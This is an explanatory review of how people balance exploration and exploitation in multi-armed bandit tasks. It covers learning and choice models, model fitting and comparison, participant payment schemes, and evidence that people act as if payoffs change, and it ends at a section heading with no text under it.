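# Human exploration in bandit tasks: how well standard models fit it, and how payment affects effort

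## The bandit task, the standard models and the ways participants are paid

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option just chosen. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine, and researchers call the options arms. The player has to balance choosing the arm that currently looks best (exploitation) with choosing another arm to learn about it (exploration). Exploitation usually earns the most in the next round, but a player who never explores can keep choosing a mediocre arm until the end.

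Researchers mostly want bandit tasks to give them a formula that predicts a person's next choice from the earlier ones, and a few numbers that describe how that person learns and explores. Neither is much use if participants are pressing keys just to finish the session, so researchers also have to consider how to pay them.

### A game of 100 rounds

Ding, Feng and Rong (2026), in *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, used one of the simplest versions of the task. Participants chose between two arms for 100 rounds, and each choice earned one point or none. One arm paid with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Participants knew the number of rounds and that the probabilities were fixed, but they had to learn the probabilities by playing. The screen always showed the number of plays and the average payoff for each arm, so memory should not have limited performance.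 Other participants played 200 rounds, or faced probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5.

A player who knew the better arm and always chose it would expect 60 points, while one who chose at random every round would expect 50. A player's regret is the shortfall from the best possible expected score, so the random player's regret is only 10 points. Luck alone moves a total by about 5 points in either direction, so a final score is a poor guide to how well one person played.

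The 123 students in the laboratory sample chose the arm with the higher average so far in about 65% of rounds, and only two did so in every round. They chose it more often when its lead was wide, and more often in the second half of the game, as one would expect from people who explore while they are unsure and then settle on one arm. But a single choice of the trailing arm could be due to curiosity, boredom or accident, and one can't tell which from the choice alone.

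In this game the payoff chances stay fixed. In the other main family they drift, and researchers then speak of a restless bandit, one of several variants in the HED Task Catalog's *Multi-Armed Bandit Task*, an entry in an inventory of psychological experiments. A common restless version has four arms, 300 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 100. *A spiking Basal Ganglia model of synchrony, exploration and decision making* gives the rule by which an arm's mean payoff m moves from one round to the next:

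m ← λm + (1 − λ)θ + e

Here e is a random step with a mean of zero, θ is a central value, and λ is a number slightly below 1. The closer λ is to 1, the more weakly the mean is pulled back towards θ. The payoff is a noisy draw around m, rounded to a whole number. When the chances of a payoff are fixed, all the useful exploration comes early, but when payoffs drift, players need to keep exploring because an arm that was poor forty rounds ago may now be the best of the four.

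### From payoffs to estimates, and from estimates to choices

Most models of bandit choice combine a learning rule, which turns payoffs into estimates of what each arm is worth, with a choice rule, which turns those estimates into probabilities of choosing each arm. Either rule can be swapped for another without changing the other part. Chakroun, Mathar, Wiehler and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, combined two learning rules with four choice rules, giving eight models to compare. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, which reanalyses some of the same data, uses 21 models.

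The usual starting point among learning rules is error correction. The model holds an estimate Q for each arm, and after a payoff r it moves the chosen arm's estimate part of the way towards what arrived:

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between expected and received reward that the update closes. The usual companion is the softmax rule, which for two arms reads:

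P(A) = exp(βQ_A) / [exp(βQ_A) + exp(βQ_B)]

The parameter β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the model picks each option with equal probability. As β grows, it picks the option with the higher estimate more often, until it does so almost every time.

For example, suppose the estimates for A and B are both 0.5, the learning rate η is 0.3, and the player chooses A and wins a point. The reward exceeds A's estimate by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so that estimate rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, to 0.65. B's stays at 0.5. If the inverse temperature β is 5, the chance of choosing A again is 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.15)), or about 0.68. If β is 20, the chance is about 0.95. If the player had won nothing, A's estimate would have fallen to 0.35, and the chance of choosing A again with β at 5 would have been about 0.32.

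In this pair of rules, β has meaning only relative to the size of the payoffs. If the same arms paid 100 points instead of one, a β of 0.05 would produce the choices that a β of 5 produces here. Comparing inverse temperatures across tasks therefore requires checking the units. The effects of η and β also overlap. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, show by simulation that both parameters affect the speed of learning and how noisy choices remain once learning is over. A high learning rate makes choices noisier because the estimates change sharply after every payoff.

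A simpler choice rule is ε-greedy, which takes the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes one of the others. Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration*, describe it as the standard form of random exploration in machine learning, where "random" means that the variability in choices is not aimed at the less-known option. Unlike softmax, ε-greedy ignores the size of the lead, so an arm that is ahead by 0.01 gets the same probability as one ahead by 0.4. The arms that are behind are all equally likely to be chosen. Ding and colleagues could check this prediction in a three-armed version of their game. Participants chose the arm with the second-best record in 22% of rounds and the arm with the worst record in 15%, which counts against ε-greedy as a literal description of people.

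People also tend to repeat earlier choices regardless of the rewards they brought, a tendency researchers call perseveration. Wilson and Collins model it with a second running score for each arm:

C ← C + η_c(a − C)

where a is 1 if the player has just chosen the arm and 0 otherwise. The softmax rule then works on βQ + β_cC in place of βQ alone. The score C contains no rewards at all, so a model built only on C describes a creature of habit that learns nothing from its winnings.

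### Models that keep track of uncertainty

The error-correcting rule stores one number for each arm, its estimated reward. It treats an estimate of 0.5 the same whether it is based on fifty plays or none, so it cannot prefer an arm because little is known about it, which researchers call directed exploration. Bayesian models also represent the uncertainty in each estimate by storing a range of plausible values.

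When payoffs are either 1 or 0, the natural way to represent the learner's belief about an arm's chance of winning is a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. The learner starts with Beta(1, 1), under which every chance of winning is equally plausible. After S wins and F misses, the belief is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), with mean (S + 1)/(S + F + 2). One win on a fresh arm therefore raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, close to the 0.65 in the worked round. The Beta learner also corrects errors, but its learning rate is 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of earlier plays of that arm. The rate is a third for the first payoff, a quarter for the next and about a fiftieth after fifty plays. With a constant η of 0.3, the latest payoff always carries a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that about 0.15, and anything more than a dozen plays old hardly counts.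 Discounting old payoffs in this way wastes evidence if the chances of winning are fixed, but is roughly right if they drift.

For payoffs on a continuous scale, the usual Bayesian learner is the Kalman filter, which keeps a mean Q and a variance σ² for each arm. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* writes it for a two-armed game in this form:

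K = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Q ← Q + K(r − Q)

σ² ← σ² − Kσ²

The gain K replaces the learning rate, and τ² is the variance of the noise in the payoffs. With that paper's starting values of σ² = 100 and τ² = 10, the gain is 0.91 for an arm's first payoff, 0.48 for the second and 0.32 for the third.

When payoffs drift, the filter needs one more step between rounds, and this step applies to every arm, whether the player chose it or not:

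Q ← λQ + (1 − λ)θ

σ² ← λ²σ² + σ_d²

where σ_d² is the variance of the random steps. An arm that the player neglects becomes more uncertain with each round, its estimate slides back towards the centre, and the gain is large again when the player finally returns to it. In the 21 models of *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, λ, θ and both variances are fixed in advance for the Bayesian learner. That keeps the model small, but it credits every participant with the same settled idea of how the payoffs move, and nobody told the participants that.

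Two choice rules make use of the stored uncertainty. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for it. In one common form, with k for the number of times the player has chosen the arm and t for the current round, the player picks the arm with the largest value of

estimate + c√(log t / (k + 1))

In round 21 of an example game, arm A has averaged 0.6 over 16 plays and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 4. With c at 0.5, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.89, so the rule selects B despite its lower average, which is an example of directed exploration. With c at 0.2, A scores higher.

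Thompson sampling achieves something similar through random draws. The player draws one plausible value for each arm from current beliefs, chooses the arm with the highest draw, sees the payoff and updates the belief about that arm. After the single win in the worked round, the belief about A is Beta(2, 1) and the belief about B is still Beta(1, 1). The probability that A's draw beats B's is then two thirds, close to the 0.68 under softmax. The two rules differ much more late in a game. If each arm has had 50 plays, with 30 wins for A and 20 for B, Thompson sampling picks A about 98% of the time, because the two beliefs now barely overlap. A softmax player with β at 5 and estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 picks A 73% of the time, and keeps choosing B in more than a quarter of rounds however long the game lasts.

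Ding and colleagues based their own model, QCARE, on that contrast. Each arm's score is its average reward so far plus a fresh random draw divided by (k + 1)^α. At α = 0.5, this is Thompson sampling with bell-shaped beliefs. The larger α is, the faster exploration declines.

The Gittins index is a score for each arm, computed from that arm's state alone. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) defines it as the highest average discounted reward a player could get from the arm by choosing the best moment to stop. Always taking the arm with the highest index is optimal when the horizon (the number of choices still to come) is infinite, the player discounts later rewards exponentially, and the arms are independent and do not change while unplayed. *The Gittins Index* (2025) notes that restless bandits violate this last condition.

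UCB and the Gittins index each select one arm and give every other arm a probability of zero, so a single deviating choice in 100 rounds is enough to refute them as descriptions of people. Researchers who fit UCB to human data therefore add noise, typically by feeding the scores into a softmax or a similar curve. A regression built on the same idea estimates how much of a person's exploration is directed and how much is random.

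### Fitting a model to one person

Once its parameters are set, a model assigns a probability to every choice a person made. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. It is always negative, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. In the worked round, the model gave A a probability of 0.68, so the player's choice adds −0.39 to the sum if it was A again and −1.14 if it was B.

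The baseline is random guessing, which gives each of two arms a probability of 0.5. Its log-likelihood is log 0.5 = −0.693 per choice, or −69.3 over 100 rounds. Any model of how a person chooses should score higher than this, and the margin shows how much of the person's choices it explains.

Maximum-likelihood fitting means searching for the values of η and β, or the model's other parameters, that bring the sum as close to zero as possible. Researchers often fit each person separately, because a single set of values for a whole group may describe nobody in it. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, prove that this problem is not convex for a wide class of error-correcting models. The likelihood may therefore have several peaks, and a program that climbs to the nearest one can stop at the wrong values. Wilson and Collins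 recommend starting the search from many random points and keeping the best result. Zhu and colleagues instead loosen a constraint. In the models they study, the weight of a past reward shrinks by a constant factor each round. They require only that the weight never grows, which makes the problem convex. Their method then performs about as well as the best existing ones in much less computing time.

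A model with more parameters will nearly always fit the data better, whether or not it is closer to the truth. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a "model" with one parameter for each choice, set to the choice itself, which fits perfectly but predicts nothing. One remedy is to penalize extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion penalizes each one by the logarithm of the number of choices and weighs this against twice the log-likelihood, so in a 100-round game an extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by about 2.3 to offset its penalty.

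The more direct remedy is out-of-sample prediction, which tests the fitted model on choices not used to fit it. Ding and colleagues fitted models to the first three quarters of each person's choices and tested them on the last quarter, which changed the models' ranking. One rival to QCARE averages the last few payoffs from each arm and passes the averages through a softmax. In an online replication, this model, which has two parameters to QCARE's one, fitted the first three quarters better, with an average log-likelihood of −66.6 against QCARE's −69.0. But QCARE predicted the last quarter better, with −21.5 against −24.9. However, this split tests models on late choices, when most of the learning is over, so it is less informative about the early rounds, where exploration matters most.

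Parameter recovery tests whether fitted parameter values are meaningful. The researcher simulates players with known parameter values, fits the model to the simulated choices and checks whether the fit recovers the known values. Wilson and Collins did this for error correction with softmax over 1,000 choices. Recovery was fairly good when β was between 1 and 10 and worse outside that range, partly because all very high values of β produce nearly the same behaviour. They also found that leaving an incidental habit out of the model, such as a preference for the left-hand button, makes the estimates of the parameters of interest less accurate, because the model treats the choices it can't explain as noise.

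Most human experiments are much shorter than 1,000 choices. When Ding and colleagues simulated QCARE players with a true α of 0.5, the average estimate was close to 0.5 even in games of 100 rounds, so the method is nearly unbiased. But individual estimates varied widely: 90% fell between 0.21 and 0.66 in one of the two payoff settings, and between 0.36 and 0.63 in the other. A single session could easily make one of two people with identical habits look like an eager explorer and the other like a cautious one. These simulations are also a favourable case because the model that produced the choices is known to be the right one, a point Wilson and Collins make about parameter recovery in general.

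### Why the best-fitting model may still fit badly

A model comparison ranks only the models included in it, so even the top-ranked model may fit poorly. In Ding and colleagues' preregistered replication, with 303 people recruited online, QCARE predicted the held-out quarter of choices clearly better than Thompson sampling with Beta beliefs. Their average log-likelihoods per person were −23.4 and −29.3. The held-out quarter was 25 choices for people who played 100 rounds and 50 for those who played 200, or about 37 on average. A coin toss over 37 choices scores roughly −25.8, so Thompson sampling did worse than chance and QCARE did only slightly better, giving the choices people made a typical probability of about 0.53.

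That doesn't make QCARE a bad model. If people choose partly at random, no model can predict their choices with an average probability near 1, and nobody knows in advance how near it could get. For this reason, Wilson and Collins think the average probability per choice has limited value as an absolute measure. They recommend simulating the fitted model on the same task and checking whether it behaves like the participants. They retell an example from Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated learner plays a game where the good arm turns bad partway through. A model that only repeats recent choices fits this learner better than one that stays after a win and shifts after a loss, because the learner's choices come in long runs. But the repeating model doesn't use rewards, so when it is simulated it never reproduces the learner's switch after the good arm turns bad, which is what the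 experiment was about.

The ranking of models can also be wrong. Wilson and Collins simulated data from five models and fitted all five to each data set. When the simulated choices were noisy, the model that combined error correction with perseveration ranked first on only 30% of the data sets it had generated. Simpler models ranked first on the rest because the penalty for extra parameters outweighed the small improvement in fit. When a published study concludes that an extra mechanism is not needed to explain people's choices, those choices may therefore have been too noisy to reveal it.

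Some of that noise comes from participants who have stopped trying. Wilson and Collins include random button-pressing among their five models and note that this behaviour is not uncommon, especially when people have no external incentive to do well. A softmax fit gives a low inverse temperature both to these participants and to those who are keenly sampling both arms to learn about them. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from the fitted value alone, so anyone who interprets it as exploration is assuming that the participant cared about the points.

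### Fees, bonuses and course credit

Participants are usually rewarded in one of three ways. A fixed payment is the same however well they perform. A performance-based bonus rises with the points they earn and normally comes on top of a fee for turning up. Course credit, common when the participants are psychology students, is also the same regardless of performance.

Ding and colleagues paid a fee plus a bonus. In the laboratory in China, the fee was 5 yuan, and each point was worth 0.4 yuan in the game with chances of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.5 yuan in the game with chances of 0.4 and 0.5, so that perfect play would earn about the same in both. Online, the fee was £1.50 and each point was worth 3 pence. Online participants took home £3.68 on average for about fifteen minutes, and more than half of that was the bonus. Very little of the bonus depended on playing well. In the 100-round game with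 chances of 0.6 and 0.4, perfect play earns 10 points more than choosing at random, worth 4 yuan in the laboratory and 30 pence online. Including the fee, an online participant could expect £3.00 for choosing at random and £3.30 for playing perfectly. "Paid for performance" describes this arrangement accurately but doesn't show how small the reward for thinking is.

Economists have treated performance pay as nearly compulsory. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, cite Camerer and Hogarth's search of the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997, which found no published experiment without performance pay. They give four reasons for the custom. First, economists believe that payoffs people notice make behaviour less variable. Second, money is easier to measure out than other rewards. Third, nearly everyone wants more money, and nobody stops wanting it partway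 through a session. The fourth reason, which they consider the most important, is that most economic experiments test theories about people who maximise something, so participants need something to maximise. Underlying the custom is the view that mental effort is a scarce resource, which people will not put into an experimenter's task without reward.

Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, traces the norm of paying participants to the psychologist Sidney Siegel, whose work around 1960 inspired the economist Vernon Smith. Smith accepted in 1976 that instructions alone can sometimes get people to play for points, but he expected such motives to be weak and erratic. In 1993, a leading textbook by Davis and Holt called the lack of noticeable financial rewards a "fatal error". Gneezy observes that it offered no evidence for this claim. The journal *Experimental Economics* still considers only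 experiments with incentives.

Many psychologists never adopted the rule. Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* from 1988 to 1997 and found that 48 of 186 studies, or 26%, used financial incentives. Excluding studies with an economist among their authors, the share was 22%. Among 106 studies of how people reason with probabilities, at most three used them. This is partly because psychologists have tended to assume that participants are cooperative and want to do well anyway, in which case a bonus would not make them try harder. It is also because much of psychology has no agreed standard of the right answer, and an experimenter cannot pay for correct choices without one. The survey covers research on judgement and decision making, and Hertwig and Ortmann say their criticisms apply less, or not at all, to research on learning, the field from which many bandit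 studies come.

Performance in a bandit task can be measured in points, so paying for it is easy, but it is harder to say whether payment helps. Gneezy, an experimental economist who wants his field to loosen its rule on performance pay, separates two assumptions in the case for such pay, that higher pay brings more effort and that more effort brings better performance. He collects cases in which each assumption fails, including some in which small payments lowered effort. In the 100-round game, a participant who takes the task seriously may also keep testing the weaker arm long after the results show which arm is better, and end up with fewer points than someone who picked an early favourite and gave the choice no more thought.

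## Fits that compare learning rules: fixed beliefs, forgetting and expected change

Learning rules differ most in how long an old payoff affects the learner's estimates. In many laboratory games the chances of a payoff stay fixed, so a learner should keep all the evidence, as a Beta learner does. People often choose as if they don't keep it all, and researchers disagree about why.

### Four models for 451 people

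*A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2008) studied 451 participants who each played 20 games during a week of psychological testing at the University of Amsterdam. Each game had four options and 15 choices. A choice earned either a reward or nothing, and each option's chance of a reward stayed fixed throughout the game. The screen showed how many rewards and failures each option had produced so far.

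They compared four models. The guessing model gives each option a probability of a quarter. Win-stay lose-shift repeats the last choice after a reward and moves to a random other option after a miss, so it ignores earlier payoffs. The success-ratio model uses the whole record and picks the option that a Beta learner would rate highest. The optimal model uses the record and the number of choices left. It works backwards, finding the best final choice for every possible record, then the best choice before that, and so on to the start of the game. Every model except guessing has a parameter for how reliably the player follows the rule, so that a single slip doesn't rule the model out.

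The optimal model also needs an assumption about how good the options tend to be, which Steyvers and colleagues let vary from person to person. Suppose that, with two choices left in a ten-choice game, one option is untried, one has a win and a miss, one has two wins and three misses, and one has a single miss. A player who thinks good options are common should pick the untried one. A player who thinks they are rare should pick the option with two wins, and someone in between should pick the option with one win and one miss. Under this model, people who explore a lot do so because they expect untried options to be good.

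Steyvers and colleagues ranked the models using Bayes factors, which compare the likelihood of a person's choices averaged over all of a model's parameter values. This penalizes flexible models, because many of their parameter values fit badly. Win-stay lose-shift fit about half of the participants best. Most of the others were split fairly evenly between the success-ratio and optimal models, and very few seemed to be guessing. These proportions hardly changed when the researchers varied their prior assumptions about how often people make mistakes.

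The method also identified the right model for at least 98% of simulated players, but each of those players followed one of the four models without error. A real participant who gives extra weight to the last three or four payoffs is assigned to the closest model, and win-stay lose-shift is the only one of the four that favours recent payoffs. The result is therefore probably better evidence of how many people rely on recent outcomes than of how many follow that particular rule.

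*Psychological models of human and optimal performance in bandit problems* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) studied far fewer people in much more detail, with ten participants playing 300 games each. Each game had two options and lasted 8 or 16 choices. Good options were common in some games and rare in others. Its four standard heuristics were win-stay lose-shift, ε-greedy, ε-greedy with exploration that declines over the game, and a rule that chooses at random for a while and then always picks the option that has done best so far.

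Their own model, τ-switch, treats the choice as a dilemma only when one option has both more wins and more misses than the other. In that case, the player tends to take the less-known option up to round τ and the better-known one afterwards. If one option is plainly better, the player tends to take it at any stage. τ-switch fit the choices of eight of the ten participants best, but only slightly better than the other heuristics with a memory. No model fit the other two participants well, and win-stay lose-shift did worst overall. The optimal time to switch in a 16-choice game was around round 7 when good options were common and round 2 when they were rare. Some participants did switch earlier when good options were rare, but others switched later or never explored.

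All the heuristics with a memory in that comparison count every past payoff equally. Lee and colleagues suggested testing some that favour recent ones.

### A learner who expects change

In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013), Zhang and Yu ran such a test on the Amsterdam data, comparing two Bayesian learners. The fixed belief model is the ordinary Beta learner, which carries its belief after each payoff unchanged into the next round. The dynamic belief model adds a step between rounds. Yu and Cohen had proposed this model earlier to explain why people react to chance runs in sequences, even after being told that the order is random.

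In the dynamic belief model, the learner supposes that each arm keeps its chance of winning from one round to the next with probability γ. Otherwise the arm gets a new chance, drawn from the same range of possibilities as at the start of the game. The belief going into the next round is therefore a mixture of the current belief and the starting belief, and its mean m follows

m ← γm + (1 − γ)m₀

where m₀ is the estimate for an untried arm. As in the Kalman filter for drifting payoffs, the step applies to unchosen arms too. With γ = 1 nothing is ever expected to change, and the model turns back into the fixed belief model.

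Suppose γ is 0.8, so the player expects an arm to change about once every five rounds, and suppose every chance of winning is equally plausible at the start. The table shows the player's estimate of one arm's chance of winning after each round, over three wins and a loss, alongside estimates from a constant learning rate of 0.3 for comparison.

| Latest result | Fixed belief | Constant learning rate | Expected change |
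|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Win | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Win | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

An untried arm stays at 0.50 throughout. After three wins and then a loss, the tried arm still leads it by 0.17 for the fixed-belief learner but by only 0.02 for the learner who expects change, so even a slight tendency to explore will make the second learner switch to the untried arm. The order of results also matters. If the loss comes before the three wins, both Bayesian learners estimate 0.67 for the tried arm.

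The expectation of change also keeps a player switching late in the game. With these numbers, an arm's estimate can never rise above 0.9, however long the arm keeps winning, so another arm can always overtake it. Estimates also recover while an arm goes unplayed. A miss on a fresh arm lowers its estimate to 0.37, but after five more rounds without a play, the estimate is back up to 0.46.

### Looking one step ahead

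Zhang and Yu combined each learning rule with several choice rules, including the knowledge gradient from operations research. For each arm, the player calculates how much one more play would, on average, raise the highest estimate of any arm, and multiplies that gain by the number of choices left after this one. The arm's score is its current estimate plus this product.

In a two-armed game, a player with fixed beliefs has had two wins and a miss on A and has not tried B. The player estimates the chance of winning at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. A win on B would raise its estimate to 0.67, above A's, while a miss would leave A the better arm at 0.6. These outcomes are equally likely, so the best estimate after trying B would average 0.633, a gain of 0.033. Playing A again brings no gain, because even a miss would only lower its estimate to B's. If ten choices will remain after this one, B scores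 0.5 + 10 × 0.033 = 0.83 against A's 0.6, and the player tries B. If only two will remain, B scores 0.57 and the player stays with A.

The rule is short-sighted because it is calculated as if the current choice were the last chance to explore, but the player repeats the calculation every round and may explore many times. The rule also takes much less work than the optimal rule, which requires evaluating every possible future of the game.

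Zhang and Yu fitted the models to 19 of each person's 20 games and tested them on the one left out, repeating this 20 times. The knowledge gradient with expected change predicted the withheld choices best. Expected change also improved the predictions of ε-greedy and the optimal rule, but the improvement for the optimal rule was not statistically significant. The fitted γ was 0.81, meaning that people chose as if the arms changed about every five rounds in 15-round games, although they had been told that the reward rates were drawn only once.

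This result can be consistent with win-stay lose-shift fitting half of the same participants well. Steyvers and colleagues did not test a model with gradual forgetting, and Zhang and Yu's main fits used one set of parameter values for all participants. The worked sequence also suggests that a player who expects frequent change will often stay after a win and shift after a loss.

The evidence for the knowledge gradient is weaker than that for expected change. When Zhang and Yu fitted each person separately, ε-greedy with expected change did almost as well as the knowledge gradient, matching early choices better but later ones worse. None of the models quite reproduced how often people stayed with an arm that had just given a reward.

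### The margin in a larger set of choices

Guo and Yu, in *Why so gloomy?* (2018), collected many more choices per person. Their 107 students each played 200 games of 15 choices, again with four arms and fixed chances. The students played an ice fishing game and received reports on whether fish were plentiful in each lake. Besides course credit, they earned 5 cents a point in five randomly selected games, an average of $1.99 for 3,000 choices.

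This time the choice rule was a form of softmax, and the researchers varied only the learning rule. A typical choice had a probability of 0.418 under the dynamic belief model, 0.404 under error correction with a constant learning rate and 0.386 under the fixed belief model, compared with 0.25 by chance. The models ranked in the same order on withheld data. The difference between 0.418 and 0.404 adds about 105 to the log-likelihood of one person's 3,000 choices, far more than the penalty for the dynamic model's extra parameter. Over a game of 15 choices, it would add only about half a point, too little to tell which of the two models fits one person better.

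Guo and Yu compared people's choices with simulations of the models in rounds where an arm had won three times in a row and then lost. People switched away from the arm more often than either the fixed belief model or the constant learning rate model predicted, and their rate was closest to that of the dynamic belief model.

A second kind of evidence, which did not depend on choices, came from 32 of the participants, who estimated after each game the chance of success at the holes they had never tried. On average they guessed too low in three of the four kinds of lake, and their guesses barely differed between rich and poor lakes. The starting estimate m₀ in the dynamic belief fits showed the same pattern, while the fixed belief model's starting estimates rose and fell with the true averages. The guesses may also have been low because people avoid holes where they already expect a low chance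 of success. Guo and Yu reply that this would not explain why the guesses were furthest below the true averages in the rich lakes.

Adding a weighted version of the knowledge gradient to the softmax rule raised the typical probability of a withheld choice only from 0.4248 to 0.4250. The rule described 44 people better with this addition and 44 better without it, and 19 were tied. The new data therefore supported the finding that people discount old payoffs, but did not clearly support the finding about how they plan.

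Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, reanalysed a three-armed task with payoffs between 1 and 100, using the Kalman filter for drifting payoffs. This filter moves its estimates towards a central value, with an update of the same form as the dynamic belief step. It fitted better than error correction for 20 of the 21 participants, even though participants had been told that the options would not change within a game. The choice of learning rule also affected the estimated bonus people attach to uncertainty, which was much larger with the Kalman filter.

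In that fit, however, the centre towards which the estimates for neglected options moved averaged about −82, on a scale that starts at 1. Players could not sensibly have believed that an arm was heading there. Guo and Yu note that the result resembles older models of forgetting, in which an option loses value while the player leaves it alone. A low centre also discourages switching, because it makes neglected arms look worse with time. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, a 2020 paper by Zhou, Guo and Yu, uses a Bayesian learner to explain why people stick to one option when several are equally good. The usual explanation had been that people learn more from good news than from bad. The same family of models can therefore produce players who switch often or players who stay with one option, depending on the value towards which the estimates move.

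### When payoffs really drift

In restless tasks, where old payoffs go out of date, Bayesian learners have mostly done well. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, the Kalman filter consistently beat error correction with a constant learning rate in a drifting four-armed task. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, point to similar evidence from a restless six-armed task. But the Kalman filter did not do better in *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task*, which studied a more complicated game with two successive choices per trial. The paper suggests that keeping track of all the drifting payoffs and their uncertainty may have been too demanding.

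Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, compared many combinations of learner and choice rule. A Kalman filter with Thompson sampling fit best for the largest number of participants. Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, then tested that combination more strictly. They set its parameters to the true noise and drift of the game instead of fitting them to participants, simulated 500 games using its own choices, and compared its average performance with that of people.

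Two online experiments had 400 and 300 participants, each paid a flat $1.70. Each person played three games of 50 choices among six options, whose average payoffs were fixed, drifted slowly or drifted fast. The measure was how often a player chose one of the two best options. The correlation between people and the model on this measure, across experiments, drift rates and stages of the game, was 0.93 to 0.96, depending on whether people were playing their first, second or third game. On average, the model chose one of the two best options only slightly more often than people did.

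That is impressive for a model with nothing adjusted to fit the data, but the correlation compares averages over blocks of five choices. Both people and the model improve during a game and do worse when payoffs drift faster, and almost any competent learner would show the same trends. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the model can predict which option a given person will take next. Many people also went through the options in order from A to F two or three times before settling down, which the model didn't reproduce.

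In the other half of the experiment, options could vanish. Each option had a counter that started at 15, fell by one whenever the player chose a different option, and returned to 15 when the player chose that one. If the counter reached zero, the option disappeared for good. People made worse choices when options could vanish. In the first experiment, with fixed payoffs, they picked one of the two best options at the end of a game 96% of the time if nothing could vanish and 82% of the time if options could. With slow drift, the figures were 68% and 54%.

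Some loss of performance was to be expected, since a good option might already have gone. The model did worse too, but people fell further behind it. They typically had three or four options left at the end, while the model kept one or two. Compared with the model, people's preference for an option grew steadily as its counter ran down, even when the option was in no immediate danger.

Navarro and colleagues consider several explanations. People may simply dislike losing an option, or the threat of losing one may make them act as if payoffs change more than they do. They may also keep spare options as insurance because they know they can't plan far ahead. The result counts against the idea that people look only one step ahead, because someone who did would readily let poor options go.

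These results also conflict with the work on expected change. When payoffs were fixed and no option could vanish, people switched about as often as a Kalman filter that assumed no change. When payoffs drifted, people switched slightly less often than the model, as if they underestimated the drift. The kind of payoff may explain the conflict. Here the options had averages between 20 and 80 and noise of only about 6 points, so one or two plays could separate a good option from a bad one. When payoffs are either one or zero, a bad run is hard to tell from a real change.

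### A flaw or a precaution

Zhang and Yu describe the discounting of old payoffs as part of a mechanism for adapting to a changing world, rather than a limitation such as memory loss. Choices alone can hardly distinguish these two explanations. Guo and Yu point out that an exponential filter, which shrinks the weight of each payoff by a constant factor on every trial, approximates the dynamic belief model well. A person whose memory fades at that rate would therefore choose in much the same way as one who remembers every payoff but gives old ones less weight because the world may have changed.

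*Information versus reward in a changing world* (Navarro and Newell, 2014) gives the best argument for calling it a precaution. It uses a related game in which a machine turns on a red or blue light, favouring one colour by 70 to 30. In each of 50 rounds, the player either watches the light and earns nothing or bets on a colour without seeing the result. A correct bet wins a point and a wrong one loses a point.

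In one illustrative pair of sequences, a simulated player who assumed that the machine never changed scored 29 when this was true, while a player who assumed a 5% chance of change in every round scored 21. When the favoured colour switched partway through, the first player scored −11 and the second scored 15. Wrongly assuming that the machine was fixed therefore lost 26 points, compared with 8 for wrongly expecting change, so a player who is unsure whether the machine changes should lean towards expecting that it does.

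The 108 human players tended to act as if change was more common than it was. Those whose machines never changed acted as if the chance of change was 3.5% per round, and those who faced changes in 1.6% of rounds acted as if it was 7.5%. These figures are rough because they come from fitting ten parameters to 25 averages per person.

In simulations of Guo and Yu's fishing game with softmax choice, mistakenly expecting change also made little difference to the best score a player could achieve, provided the starting estimate m₀ was low enough. People's starting estimates were low, but not low enough to achieve that score.

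It is harder to believe that people really expect change at the fitted rates. The rates were 3.5% per round in Navarro and Newell's unchanging games, 19% in the Amsterdam data and between a quarter and a third in the fishing game, although nothing changed within a game in any of them. In the fishing game, the rate was also higher in rich lakes than in poor ones, and participants played 200 games without coming to trust that the holes were stable. The parameter may reflect several things, including boredom and lapses of attention, and neural networks fitted to people's choices also pick up effects of memory.

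Memory failure alone doesn't easily explain how people played in the Amsterdam and fishing experiments, because players could see the past results on the screen. They may have ignored the display and reacted to the last few outcomes, but that would be more a matter of attention or effort than of memory.

Navarro and Newell came closest to separating forgetting from expected change. Some of their games showed the same sequence of lights to people who had been told to expect changes and people who had not. The groups behaved alike in the first game. By the third and fifth games, those who had lived through real changes watched less at the start and kept checking more later on, even though both groups saw the same lights. Experience had altered how long people trusted what they had seen. Memory that fades at a fixed rate can't explain this, because both groups would have forgotten equally fast.

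## Experiments that separate information-seeking from random choice

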